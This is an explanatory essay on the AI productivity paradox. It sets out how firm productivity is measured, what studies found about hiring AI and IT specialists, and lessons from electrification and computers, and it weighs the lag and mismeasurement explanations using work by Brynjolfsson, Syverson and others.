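# The AI productivity paradox: why hiring AI talent does not automatically raise firm productivity

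## What firm productivity measures and what the paradox claims

The AI productivity paradox is that firms have spent money on artificial intelligence (AI), including on people who can build it, but their measured productivity has risen little or not at all. The name recalls economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) argued that the same thing was happening again with AI. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

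Company data give a more mixed picture. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) followed American listed firms outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018. Firms that hired more AI specialists grew faster in sales and staff, but their productivity did not improve. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) found productivity gains from 2018 to 2024 at firms that built up their AI staff. The paradox is therefore a claim about particular years as well as a particular measure. It does not imply that AI fails at its tasks or does nothing for the companies that buy it, since a firm can grow quickly and please its shareholders without becoming more productive.

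### Two measures of productivity

Productivity is the amount of output a producer gets from a given amount of input. Labour productivity, the simplest version, is output per worker or per hour. Researchers who work with company accounts usually measure it as sales per worker or value added per worker, where value added is sales minus the cost of materials and services bought from others.

The trouble with labour productivity is that it leaves out everything except labour. A bakery with automatic ovens sells more bread per baker than one with hand-fed ovens, but it has also paid for the ovens. Total factor productivity (TFP) corrects for this by comparing output with all the measured inputs together. The usual starting point is the Cobb-Douglas production function:

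Y = A × K^a × L^b × M^c

Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and machines, L is labour and M is materials. Each exponent gives the weight of its input, so if b is 0.7, 1% more labour yields about 0.7% more output. TFP is A, which a researcher finds by dividing output by the rest of the right-hand side. When Y is value added, M drops out because the cost of materials has already been subtracted. Babina and colleagues estimated the relation between sales, employment and capital separately for each industry, and measured a firm's TFP as the part of its sales that the estimate did not explain.

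TFP is therefore a leftover, and the economist Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance" in 1956. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, notes that output from unrecorded inputs, such as unusually able staff or home-made software, shows up in the data as productivity, which matters a good deal for AI. He also points out that one common way of setting the exponents, from each input's share of costs, assumes that firms can change their inputs without adjustment costs. That assumption fits poorly with a firm reorganising around a new technology.

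A second problem is measuring output. Researchers seldom know how many units a firm made or what it charged for each, so they take its revenue and remove inflation with a price index for the whole industry. As Haltiwanger (2016) explains, this leaves the firm's own prices in its measured productivity. Suppose two furniture makers each use the same timber and hours of work to make 1,000 tables, and one sells them at $500 and the other at $550. The second has 10% higher revenue TFP, although the two workshops are equally efficient. The higher figure is fair if its tables are better, but it reflects market power if the maker can charge more merely because it has no rival nearby.

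The error can also hide a real gain. Suppose a workshop learns to make 10% more tables from the same inputs and cuts its price by about 9% to sell them. Its revenue stays flat, and so does its revenue TFP. Babina and colleagues considered this possibility and reported that firms investing in AI had not changed their markups (the ratio of price to cost). This doesn't rule out a hidden gain, because a firm's markup stays the same when its costs and prices fall by the same proportion.

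### AI talent and the assets it builds

In this literature, AI talent means employees whose jobs need skills specific to building or deploying AI, so an accountant who drafts letters with a chatbot does not count. Babina and colleagues used about 180 million American job advertisements to measure how often each skill appeared alongside core AI skills such as machine learning. Of the advertisements that asked for TensorFlow, a software library for building neural networks, 90% also asked for a core AI skill, compared with 0.3% of those that asked for Microsoft Office. They then searched resumes for the most AI-specific terms to identify AI workers. By this count, AI workers made up 0.04% of the staff of American listed firms in 2007 and 0.29% in 2018.

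A count of AI specialists leaves out other people who use AI. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, warns that some datasets record the invention of AI and others its use, that some record in-house work and others outsourced work, and that these differences alone can lead studies to different conclusions. For example, a company that subscribes to an AI service but employs no specialists may score zero in one dataset and count as an adopter in another.

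Economists expect much of AI because they think it may be a general-purpose technology. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adopt a definition in which such a technology spreads through the whole economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions. The steam engine, for example, was first used to pump water out of coal mines. It later drove factory machinery, ships and railways, and the railways in turn needed standard time to run their schedules. Whether AI will qualify is still debated, but it already has uses in nearly every industry.

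Much of the money spent on the inventions that follow a general-purpose technology goes into intangible capital, which means lasting assets without physical form, such as software, data, trained staff and redesigned processes. Organisation capital is the part of intangible capital that consists of a firm's own knowledge, routines and systems. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) give an example from a car plant that is unrelated to AI. Workers on the line wrote the problems they met on whiteboards, and managers used the notes to change the process for everyone in a similar position. The knowledge that individual workers gained thus became part of the plant's organisation capital, and it would have been of little use to a rival with a different line.

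Complementary investment is the additional spending a new technology needs to yield much, such as on cleaning up data, training staff or changing who makes decisions. The need for it is the main reason that hiring AI specialists may not raise productivity by itself. Babina and colleagues caution against reading their growth results as the effect of adding AI workers alone, since adopting AI probably also required other spending on product development.

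The firm also bears adjustment costs, which are the output and money it loses during the reorganisation. McElheran and colleagues describe how factory managers who do not yet trust an AI-enabled process may run a parallel line as a backup or hold more half-finished goods. A learning algorithm that looks for better machine settings also has to try worse ones, and each trial reduces output.

### One firm, 20 specialists

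A firm has 1,000 workers and $100 million of value added, or $100,000 per worker. It hires 20 AI specialists, who spend a year building a system that forecasts demand. Nothing else changes that year. Their wages reduce the firm's profit but not its value added, because a firm pays both wages and profits out of value added. The system later helps the firm launch a new product, and value added and headcount both rise by 10%.

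| Stage | Workers | Value added | Value added per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before hiring | 1,000 | $100 million | $100,000 |
| Building the system | 1,020 | $100 million | about $98,000 |
| After the new product | 1,122 | $110 million | about $98,000 |

The firm is a tenth larger than in the year of building, but its labour productivity has not changed since then and is still 2% below where it began. If the same 1,020 people had made the new product without extra staff, value added per worker would have reached about $107,800. Productivity rises only when output grows faster than inputs, so a new product that needs its own sales team, engineers and support staff may never raise it.

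TFP gives nearly the same result as value added per worker, but it also depends on how much capital the firm uses. With weights of 0.3 for capital and 0.7 for labour, TFP falls by about 1.4% in the year of building, when the firm uses 2% more labour for the same output. If the new product then needs 10% more capital as well as 10% more labour, TFP stays at that lower level. If the firm can make the product with its existing machines, TFP rises by almost 3%, even though value added per worker is unchanged.

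The table also leaves out the new forecasting system that the firm owned at the end of the year of building. If the system was worth $2 million and the accounts had included it in output, value added would have been $102 million, or $100,000 per worker, with no dip. This omission is the starting point for the productivity J-curve, a model in which measured productivity first lags and later climbs above its old trend.

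### How researchers compare firms

Nobody can observe the same firm both with and without its 20 specialists, so researchers have to compare different firms, whose productivity varies widely even without AI. According to Syverson, an American factory at the 90th percentile of productivity in its industry makes on average almost twice as much from the same measured inputs as one at the 10th. Much of the difference persists from year to year.

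Selection bias arises when the firms that adopted AI were already different from those that did not. In *Firm Data on AI*, younger and more productive firms used AI more. In a simple comparison, a lead that these firms may have had all along would look like an effect of AI. The bias can also come from differences other than productivity. Among the listed firms that Babina and colleagues studied, larger firms and those with more cash went on to hire more AI workers, while TFP in 2010 did not reliably predict which firms would.

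Studies usually report the effect of "a one-standard-deviation increase" in AI. The standard deviation measures how widely firms spread around their average, and researchers use it because raw changes in the share of AI workers are too small to interpret easily. AI hiring is very uneven. Between 2010 and 2018, the median listed firm did not raise its share of AI workers at all, while the firm at the 99th percentile raised it by 2.2 percentage points. A one-standard-deviation increase therefore describes a firm that invests heavily in AI, not a typical one. McElheran and colleagues apply the measure to an index of how many AI technologies and AI-assisted business functions a factory reports, so their results are not directly comparable with those based on the share of AI workers.

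Fixed effects are the first defence against selection bias. A firm fixed effect is a separate constant for each firm that absorbs its permanent advantages and disadvantages, such as a good location or a famous brand, so each firm is compared with itself over time. An industry fixed effect does the same for industries, so banks are compared with banks. A related method, long differences, compares the change in a firm's AI staff over several years with the change in its productivity over the same years. None of these methods removes bias from other factors that change during the same period. If a new chief executive hires AI specialists and reorganises the sales force in the same year, fixed effects cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

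To isolate AI's effect on productivity, economists look for an instrumental variable: a factor that shifts a firm's use of AI but affects its productivity in no other way. Babina and colleagues used firms' existing ties to universities that were strong in AI research before 2010, when few companies outside the technology sector were interested in it. Those universities later produced more AI graduates, so firms that already recruited from them could hire AI specialists more easily once the boom began. The weak point of any instrument is that it may affect productivity in other ways. A university strong in AI may be strong in other fields too, and its graduates may raise a firm's productivity for reasons unrelated to AI. The researchers therefore controlled for firms' ties to top-ranked universities and to those strong in computer science generally, and they checked that firms with ties to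 AI-strong universities had not been growing faster before 2010.

Even a good instrumental variable identifies the effect of AI only on firms whose decision to adopt it depended on that variable. The effect may be very different for firms that would have adopted AI regardless. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge this limit and do not extend their estimates to digitally advanced businesses that were ready for AI anyway.

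When a study finds "no significant effect", its estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero. For example, an estimated gain of 1% with a margin of error of four percentage points is compatible with anything from a 3% loss to a 5% gain, and a 5% gain would be worth having.

### Candidate explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues set out four explanations for the missing gains and favour the fourth. AI may do less for output than its enthusiasts expect. The gains may be real but badly measured, because the statistics miss part of what the technology produces. A few firms may capture most of the benefit and waste much of it fighting over who gets it, which leaves the average firm no better off. Or the gains may be late, because firms must first build up intangible capital and reorganise, which can take many years.

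Babina and colleagues offer another explanation, in which AI specialists help a firm develop new products. The firm adds people and equipment to make them, so it grows while its productivity stays the same. This explanation doesn't require an error in the figures or a delay in the gains.

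## Computers and the first productivity paradox, 1987 to 2012

Economists first proposed most of these explanations in the debate about computers. Solow made his remark about the computer age in passing, in a *New York Times* book review of July 1987. But according to *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000), economists began almost overnight to treat the paradox he described as the leading puzzle of the period.

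American labour productivity grew by 3.4% a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 1.2% a year from 1979 to 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. Output per hour doubles in about 21 years at the earlier rate and about 58 at the later one. David's measure of TFP, which adjusts for changes in the quality of labour and capital, grew by about 1.4% a year from 1929 to 1966 and by 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989. Meanwhile, the computing power delivered to American buyers had risen more than a hundredfold since 1970.

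### Brynjolfsson's review of 1993

In *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology*, Brynjolfsson (1993) searched 30 journals for research on information technology (IT) and productivity, and argued that national figures could hardly settle whether IT raised productivity. The stock of IT was then worth about 10% of a year's national output, so a 20% annual return would add 2% to output. Because firms had built up that stock over some 30 years, the gain came to less than 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. Returns anywhere from a 20% loss to a 40% gain would have changed annual growth by only about 0.1 percentage points.

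Research on firms and industries was more worrying. Among the studies that Brynjolfsson reviewed, Loveman's covered 60 business units over five years and found that IT added roughly nothing to their output. Morrison and Berndt estimated that American manufacturers got about 80 cents of value from each additional dollar they spent on IT. Cron and Sobol looked at 138 medical supply wholesalers and found that the heavy computer users performed either very well or very badly. One explanation is that computers help well-run firms and add to the confusion in badly run ones.

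Brynjolfsson sorted the possible explanations into mismeasurement, lags, redistribution and mismanagement, and thought that mismeasurement might account for most of the gap. A clothing maker that uses computers to offer more colours and sizes gives customers something they value, but each shirt costs more to make, so the company's measured productivity falls. Inputs were mismeasured too, because firms charged software and training to the year they bought them, although the benefits lasted several years. As long as spending rose every year, the cost of each new round would hide the benefits of the previous round.

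One explanation was that returns lagged because firms needed time to learn to use computers well. Many executives in one survey expected to wait as long as five years for a return. Another explanation was redistribution, in which one firm gains at another's expense, as when better market research wins customers from a rival. Brynjolfsson pointed out that this could explain weak national figures but not weak results inside firms, because the firm that won the customers would show higher sales. The most pessimistic explanation was that managers might be buying computers by outdated rules of thumb, or adding them to old ways of working that cancelled the benefit.

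A quarter of a century later, Brynjolfsson and colleagues listed possible explanations for the AI productivity paradox and favoured lags between adoption and productivity gains. By then, historical evidence and several firm-level studies had strengthened the case for lags.

### Why factories had to be rebuilt

The economic historian Paul David made the best-known argument that productivity gains from computers would take time to appear. In *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990), he compared computers with dynamos, or electric generators. He suggested that an observer in 1900 could have made Solow's remark about dynamos. Factories had begun to use electric motors in the 1880s, but productivity in American manufacturing did not rise sharply until the 1920s.

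*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how one engine in a steam-powered factory turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work called for a different order. All the shafts turned from morning until night, even when few machines were in use, and a single breakdown could stop the whole factory.

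The first factory owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In some textile mills, one large motor drove more than a thousand looms this way. From the 1890s, some factories divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, so that a department could run or stop independently. In the last stage, called unit drive, factories put a motor on every machine and eliminated the shafts.

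Switching to electric motors saved little on energy, though that was the obvious reason to do it. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel for power was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production, so the saving was less than 1% of total cost. Factories gained more from changing their layout. Once machines no longer had to line up with shafts, manufacturers could arrange them in the order of the work and move materials with overhead cranes, which the shafts and belts had blocked. The US Government Printing Office fitted in 40 more presses without adding floor area. In 1901 Francis Crocker, an electrical engineer at Columbia University, reported that factories often gained 20 or 30% in output with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Crocker had a financial interest in electric drive, since he had co-founded a company that made electric motors.

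Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and about 78% in 1929. Devine's figures for manufacturing as a whole show that the gains came late. Output per hour rose by 87% in the 40 years to 1919 and by another 72% in the next ten. Output per unit of capital halved over those 40 years, then rose by about half in the 1920s.

Factories waited partly because of cost. Under group drive, one motor could be fairly small because the machines it served seldom all needed full power at once. Unit drive needed a motor for each machine's peak load, which often meant five to seven times as much motor capacity. David also stressed that an owner with a serviceable factory built around shafts had little reason to tear it down. The new layouts therefore spread as old plants wore out and firms built new ones. Some plants never changed, and a shoe factory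 in Maine drove its machines from line shafts until 1962.

This history shows that a technology can be widely known, and even widely installed, for decades before it raises productivity much. It is weaker evidence on how much electricity contributed to the 1920s surge, since Devine says only that the engineers' accounts are consistent with the timing.

### Returns that grow over longer periods

If computers followed the same path, a firm that bought them should gain more after several years than after one. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003), in *Computing Productivity*, tested this on 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. A survey company tracked individual pieces of computer equipment at about 25,000 business sites and estimated the market value of each. Brynjolfsson and Hitt combined these values with the firms' published accounts and calculated each firm's TFP growth without counting computers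 as an input. They then measured how closely that growth followed growth in the firm's computer stock over periods of one to seven years.

Over one year, computers contributed about as much as they cost, as economists expect of an ordinary investment. Over five to seven years, they contributed up to five times as much. In one version of the analysis in an earlier draft of the paper (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2000), a 1% increase in computer capital went with 0.009% more output over one year and 0.044% more over seven, while computers made up about 1% of the value of output.

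If a firm with $1 billion of value added spends $10 million a year on its computers, increasing them by 10% would cost $1 million a year. On the one-year estimate, its output would rise by about $0.9 million a year, so the added computers would roughly pay for themselves. On the seven-year estimate, its output would rise by $4.4 million a year. Brynjolfsson and Hitt think the larger figure also includes the return on complementary investments that the accounts did not record.

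The draft also describes a wholesaler that introduced a computerised stock system and reorganised how it handled goods. Its TFP grew by more than 9% a quarter. The firm sharply cut the stock it held of each item but used the savings to carry more products, so its total stock hardly changed. A researcher who looked only at total stock would have missed much of the gain.

The method weakens the long-run estimates. Eight years of data contain only one seven-year change for each firm, so the largest estimates rest on the fewest observations. A firm that keeps buying computers for seven years may also have had unusually able managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitt tried to isolate the effect of computers with instrumental variables, such as the share of a firm's personal computers already connected to a network, and found broadly similar results, but they called their instruments "clearly less than ideal".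 A comparison with research and development (R&D) was more reassuring. R&D spending probably depends on many of the same firm traits, yet its estimated effect did not grow as the period lengthened.

### Skills, reorganisation and management

Brynjolfsson and Hitt inferred reorganisation from the pattern of returns. For *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002), Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt instead surveyed about 300 large American companies in the mid-1990s about how much authority they gave to teams and individual workers, and matched the answers to data on each company's computers. Firms with more computers tended to have more decentralised work and better-educated staff. Computers also contributed more to output in firms with these features, which is what economists mean by complements. But the researchers asked about organisation only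 once, so they could not measure what happened after a firm reorganised. Firms that were already well run may have adopted both computers and decentralised work.

Studies of individual factories show the mechanism more clearly. *How Does Information Technology Really Affect Productivity?* followed plants in one narrow industry, valve manufacturing. Plants that bought computer-controlled equipment cut the time needed to set up, run and inspect a job. Shorter set-up times made it cheaper to switch between products, so these plants moved towards custom valves. They also began to require more technical and problem-solving skills from their machine operators.

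American productivity growth accelerated after 1995 and Europe's did not, although European firms could buy the same computers. *Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) found that British workplaces owned by American multinationals got more output from their IT than those owned by other multinationals. When an American company took over a British workplace, the productivity of its IT rose, which did not happen after takeovers by other foreign companies. Using a separate survey of management in seven European countries, the paper traced most of the American advantage to "people management", meaning how firms hire, promote, reward and dismiss staff.

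The takeover result is the hardest to explain by selection bias, because the same workplaces are compared before and after the change of owner. American buyers may still have picked workplaces that were about to improve anyway.

*Organizational Redesign, Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity* followed Canadian workplaces over time and found no evidence that combining computers with reorganisation had any substantial effect on productivity. This counts against the stronger claims of complementarity, because the study compared each workplace with itself. However, a few years of data may be too short to capture a slow process. On balance, the evidence for complementarity is stronger for large American firms than for firms in general.

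### What the late-1990s boom proves about lags

Between 1995 and 2000 American labour productivity grew by about 2.6% a year, roughly double the rate of the previous two decades. David had predicted this acceleration. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* describes a similar pattern for electricity and computers, with about 25 slow years followed by ten fast ones.

The productivity boom of the late 1990s disproved the strongest form of the paradox, that computers would never show up in the statistics. It is poor evidence for any particular lag between buying computers and benefiting from them, partly because a rival explanation also predicts a boom. In 1993 Brynjolfsson calculated that computers were still too small a part of the economy to affect national growth, and he expected the effect to become visible soon if they were productive at all. On that view, growth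 would rise once firms had enough computers, even if they did not learn or reorganise first.

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argued in 1999 that productivity had grown enormously in the industries that made computers, but that the industries that used them showed little sign of such growth. Firms also buy more computers when prices fall, which raises output per hour without any improvement in TFP, just as the automatic ovens did for the bakery. Both developments can occur without a delayed payoff from reorganisation.

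The length of the lag also depends on the starting date chosen. Counting from the early 1970s gives about 25 years, but businesses had been using computers since the 1950s, which gives more than 40. Two historical episodes with flexible starting dates aren't enough to predict how long the next technology will take. David himself wrote in January 2000 that the gains from such a transition were not assured, because firms might spend heavily on methods that turned out to be dead ends. The computer boom faded after 2005, sooner than many had expected.

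The firm-level evidence is stronger because it predates the boom. Brynjolfsson and Hitt found a link between computers and productivity in data that end in 1994, before the national figures improved. European firms had as long to adjust as American ones, but their productivity growth did not speed up, so time alone was not enough.

### Counting staff instead of machines

Most of this research measured technology by the value of a firm's hardware, which left out software and the people who made the equipment useful. Prasanna Tambe, then at New York University, and Lorin Hitt used the employment histories that people post on job sites to estimate how many IT workers firms had. A resume written in 2007 also records where its author worked in 1995, so a single collection of resumes can provide estimates for many past years. Babina and colleagues later applied the same idea to AI.

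Tambe and Hitt (2012), in *The Productivity of Information Technology Investments*, used such records to estimate the number of IT staff at American firms from 1987 to 2006. They found that returns to IT were lower in midsize firms than in the largest ones, but that the benefits took longer to arrive in the largest firms, as Brynjolfsson and Hitt had found with hardware. Returns were higher from 2000 to 2006 than in any earlier period, so large firms were apparently still finding new uses for IT after the boom.

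They also checked for reverse causation, since productive firms can afford more IT staff. A statistical method designed to remove that bias lowered the estimated return by only about 10%, which suggests that selection bias in the earlier IT studies was modest. The result is not evidence about AI, whose early adopters may have been a much more unusual group.

*Big Data Investment, Skills, and Firm Value* (Tambe, 2014) also used staff data, to study a single technology. It chose Hadoop, a program that splits the processing of very large datasets across many ordinary computers. The retailer Sears had needed six weeks to analyse the marketing data for its loyalty scheme, but with Hadoop it could do so every week. Because the software was free and the hardware was cheap, most of the expense was for people who knew how to run it, so counting those people came close to measuring the whole investment.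 Tambe found them through the skills that users list on LinkedIn, which then had over 175 million members.

From 2006 to 2011, Hadoop investment was associated with 3% faster productivity growth, but only in firms that already held large amounts of data and were in local labour markets where other firms were also investing in Hadoop. Tambe found no measurable return outside those markets.

Tambe (2016), in a research brief on the study, explains that location mattered so much because universities did not yet teach Hadoop. People learned it on the job, and firms got their expertise by hiring from other early adopters. When he collected the data, Silicon Valley had more than 30% of the workers with Hadoop skills but only 4% of American IT employment, so firms there could find experienced people far more easily than firms elsewhere. In *Job Hopping, Knowledge Spillovers, and Regional Returns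 to Information Technology Investments* (2010), Tambe and Hitt had already attributed part of the regional difference in returns to IT to this movement of staff between firms.

Silicon Valley firms might have done well for other reasons, such as a booming local economy. Tambe checked this in two ways. Firms that had not invested in Hadoop did no better in places where many others had, so the benefit did not reach everyone in the region. He also ran the same test on SQL, an older database language that workers could learn at university and employers could hire for anywhere, and found that returns to SQL skills did not depend on location.

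These checks make a purely regional explanation unlikely, but they do not show what would have happened if an Ohio firm with little data had hired ten Hadoop engineers. The firms in the study chose to invest, and those that expected the most from Hadoop probably invested first. LinkedIn profiles also contain only what people report about themselves.

Tambe's conclusions are also relevant to firms deciding whether to hire AI specialists. He suggested that a company far from the centres of expertise might do better to keep using older databases, or to wait until the skills became common and cheap. The early advantage would shrink as universities and other employers trained more people. He added that even a firm with the right staff might have to change its data, its management practices and its rules for who controls the data.

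Counting specialists was a suitable measure for Hadoop because specialists did most of the work. Tambe (2025), in *Workforce Reskilling for AI*, finds that AI differs from earlier business technologies in this respect, and that firms gain more from it when technical skills are spread across their experts in other fields.

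## Four explanations for missing AI gains, 2017

American productivity growth slowed again after 2004. Output per hour rose by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 but by only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016. In September 2017 Brynjolfsson and colleagues presented a paper on the AI paradox at a conference. They found that growth had also slowed in 28 of the 29 other countries for which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had figures. The financial crisis was not the main cause, since growth still slowed in nearly all of these countries when 2008 and 2009 were left out.

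Machine learning meanwhile improved quickly. The error rate of image-recognition software on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell from over 30% in 2010 to less than 5% in 2016, about the human error rate on the same task. Yearly investment in private AI companies rose from $589 million in 2012 to more than $5 billion in 2016.

### What each explanation predicts

One explanation, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues call "false hopes", is that AI will do less than its enthusiasts expect. Productivity growth would then stay low, and the optimists would eventually change their minds. Earlier predictions about technology have also proved too optimistic. Nuclear power never became too cheap to meter, and in 1967 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted that the problem of creating AI would be largely solved within a generation.

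To show that larger gains were plausible, the paper estimated what a few existing technologies could do. About 3.5 million Americans drove for a living in 2016. If self-driving vehicles cut that number to 1.5 million, private firms could produce the same output with 120 million workers instead of 122 million, raising productivity by 1.7%, or 0.17 percentage points a year over ten years. Cutting call centre staff by 60% would add about another 1% in total. Together, these gains would restore less than a fifth of the 1.5 points by which annual productivity growth had fallen, so the optimistic case depends on AI spreading to many more uses.

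Some impressive gains are also too small to matter nationally. A Google DeepMind system cut the energy used to cool a data centre by 40%, but all American data centres together spent only about $2 billion a year on cooling. If all of them had matched that saving, the total would have been $0.8 billion a year in an economy of more than $18 trillion.

If a few firms were capturing the gains from AI and wasting much of them in competing with each other, the gap between the best firms and the rest should have widened, with almost no benefit for the typical worker. That gap had grown, and two of the most profitable uses of AI at the time, targeting online advertisements and automated trading, largely involved this kind of competition. But gains can be unequal without being wasted, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no proof that the waste was large enough to cancel the benefit.

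According to the mismeasurement explanation, people already enjoy the gains from AI, but the statistics miss them. Syverson (2018) writes in *Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?* that this explanation implies "no current slowdown".

Brynjolfsson and colleagues favoured lags as the explanation, because lags allow both the optimists and the statistics to be right. Investors pay for what they expect a technology to do, while productivity figures measure what firms have already produced, and the two can differ widely in periods of rapid change. Firms first have to accumulate enough of the new technology, and then identify and pay for the complementary investments. Online shopping followed this pattern. Investors and the press were already excited about it in the late 1990s, when it made up 0.2% of American retail sales, but two decades later its share was only approaching 10%. Retailers had to build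 a distribution network, and customers had to change their habits.

The paper also compared the computer era with the spread of electric motors and the internal combustion engine. In both eras, productivity growth slowed again after the fast decade. In the earlier era it then recovered, to 2.7% a year from 1933 to 1940, so a technology can raise productivity in more than one wave. This is weak evidence that computers will bring a second wave, because it is a single case and the economy was also recovering from the Great Depression in those years.

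The lag explanation was difficult to test in 2017 because it predicted the same low figures as false hopes. The two differed only in their predictions for later years, and because the lag explanation set no time limit, many years of low figures could pass without disproving it. An eventual gain was not assured either, as David had warned of computers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research on American firms more than five years old, in which declines at some firms offset productivity improvements at others.

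### How output escapes the statistics

Economists could test the mismeasurement explanation without waiting. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, so they can miss an improvement in two ways.

The first explanation is that output figures can miss much of the value of products that cost little or nothing. These figures have never included consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they do pay. When people replace paid phone calls and text messages with WhatsApp, they spend less and measured output can fall, even though they are better off. National accounts also treat Google and Facebook much like advertising agencies. Advertisers pay for the service, so it counts as a cost of making their products and adds nothing to household consumption.

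The second explanation is that price indexes may miss improvements in quality. Suppose people spend $1 billion on laptops in each of two years and pay the same price per laptop, but the second year's models are 10% better. Real output has risen by 10%, yet measured output stays the same if the price index ignores the improvement. In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) found this kind of error in the official price index for business computers. From 2010 it moved almost exactly with the average price paid, as if computers had not improved in five years. For computers and related equipment as a whole, their own index fell by 18.6% a year from 2004 to 2014, while the official one fell by 6.6%.

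The statistics do miss output, but they also missed it before 2004. An error that lowers measured growth by the same amount every year cannot cause a slowdown. To explain the fall in productivity growth from 2.8% to 1.3%, the statistics would have to miss about 1.5 percentage points more growth a year than they did during the boom.

### Whether the hidden gains are large enough

Syverson (2016), in the working paper *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (published in a journal in 2017), first calculated how much output was missing. Quarterly productivity growth fell by roughly a third of a percentage point after 2004. Over the 43 quarters to the third quarter of 2015, the shortfall compounds to about 15% of GDP, or $2.7 trillion a year. That is $8,400 per American, which Syverson considered a conservative figure. If mismeasurement explains the whole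 slowdown, the average American must receive that much more in unrecorded benefits than in 2004.

He then compared this sum with estimates of what the internet is worth to its users beyond what they pay. Four studies of broadband, updated to 2015, gave between $17 billion and $132 billion a year, at most 5% of the missing output. A method devised by the economists Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow gives much more, because it counts the time people spend online as well as the money. Syverson valued 10.8 hours of leisure a day at the average after-tax wage of $21.90 and added disposable income, for a total of $128,400 per person. Goolsbee and Klenow's highest estimate put the benefit of the internet at 3% of such a total, or about $3,850. Syverson multiplied this by the 80% of people who had broadband and subtracted the equivalent sum for 2004. The result was $842 billion, less than a third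 of the missing output, even though he valued everyone's leisure at the average wage, including that of people without jobs.

Next, Syverson calculated how fast the digital industries, broadly defined to include computer manufacturing, telecommunications, publishing and film, would have had to grow to account for the missing $2.7 trillion. Their real value added grew by 64% from 2004 to 2015. With the missing output included, it would have become nearly five times as large, and output per worker would have risen by 363%. By comparison, output per worker rose by 83% in durable goods manufacturing, which led the 1995 to 2004 boom. The digital industries made up only 7.7% of GDP in 2004, so the missing output would have been twice their own size.

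If productivity statistics were missing gains from digital products, measured productivity growth should have slowed most in the countries that used or produced the most of these products. Syverson found no such relation, either with the share of households that had broadband or with the share of output from digital industries. The test is rough because it covers only about 25 countries and uses broadband figures from a single year, but the estimated effect of broadband was almost exactly zero.

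His last test used gross domestic income, the total income earned in producing GDP, which should in principle equal GDP. From 2005 to 2014 recorded income exceeded recorded output by about 0.4% of GDP a year, as one would expect if firms were paying workers to make things they then gave away. But the gap first appeared in 1998, during the boom, and over the slow decade employees' share of income fell while the share going to profits rose.

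Byrne and colleagues corrected the official figures item by item. They used a slightly different productivity series, in which business-sector growth fell from 3.26% to 1.44% a year.

| Growth in output per hour, % a year | 1995–2004 | 2004–2014 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 3.26 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| Better price indexes for computers, other equipment and software | +0.38 | +0.19 | +0.19 |
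| Intangible investment missing from the accounts, such as training | +0.11 | −0.01 | +0.12 |
| Internet access, online shopping, imports and oil and gas drilling | about −0.10 | about +0.10 | about −0.20 |
| Corrected | about 3.65 | about 1.72 | about 1.93 |

The corrections raise growth in both periods, but more during the boom, so the slowdown becomes slightly larger. This is mainly because America stopped making most of its own computers. Domestic production of computers and communications equipment fell from 2.9% of business value added in the late 1990s to 0.5% in 2014. When a firm buys an imported computer, an error in its price affects investment and imports equally, so the error cancels out in GDP.

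The effect on TFP is smaller still, because better equipment counts as both more output and more input. Suppose the statistics miss 2 points a year of growth in equipment investment. If this investment is 20% of output, true output grows 0.4 points faster than the published figure. In the long run, however, the stock of equipment also grows 2 points faster. If the stock has a weight of 30% in production, it accounts for 0.6 points of growth, so true TFP growth is 0.2 points lower than published. At first, while investment is rising and the stock has not caught up, true TFP growth can instead be higher than published. The J-curve model of 2018 to 2021 treats this case formally.

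Free digital services hardly change the result. Counting them as household consumption, valued at what they cost to provide, changes growth by less than 0.01 percentage points a year. The effect is small because advertising pays for these services, all advertising equals only about 1.3% of business output, and much of what Google and Facebook gained came from newspapers and other older media. Estimates that count users' time are larger, at about 0.3 points a year. Byrne and colleagues leave these out because people create that benefit with their own leisure, as they do when they play football with their children. Including it would explain only a sixth of the slowdown.

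In a comment printed with the paper by Byrne and colleagues, Robert Gordon thought them too dismissive of free services. He calculated that Syverson's $842 billion equaled 0.6 points of growth a year, or a third of the slowdown. But he added that GDP had also missed enormous benefits from earlier inventions, such as running water and the fall in infant deaths from 22% of births in 1890 to about 1% in 1950. He also noted that statistical methods had changed little since 1947. For mismeasurement to explain the whole record, the error would have had to grow by about 1.5 points a year after 1973, shrink by as much after 1995 and grow again after 2004.

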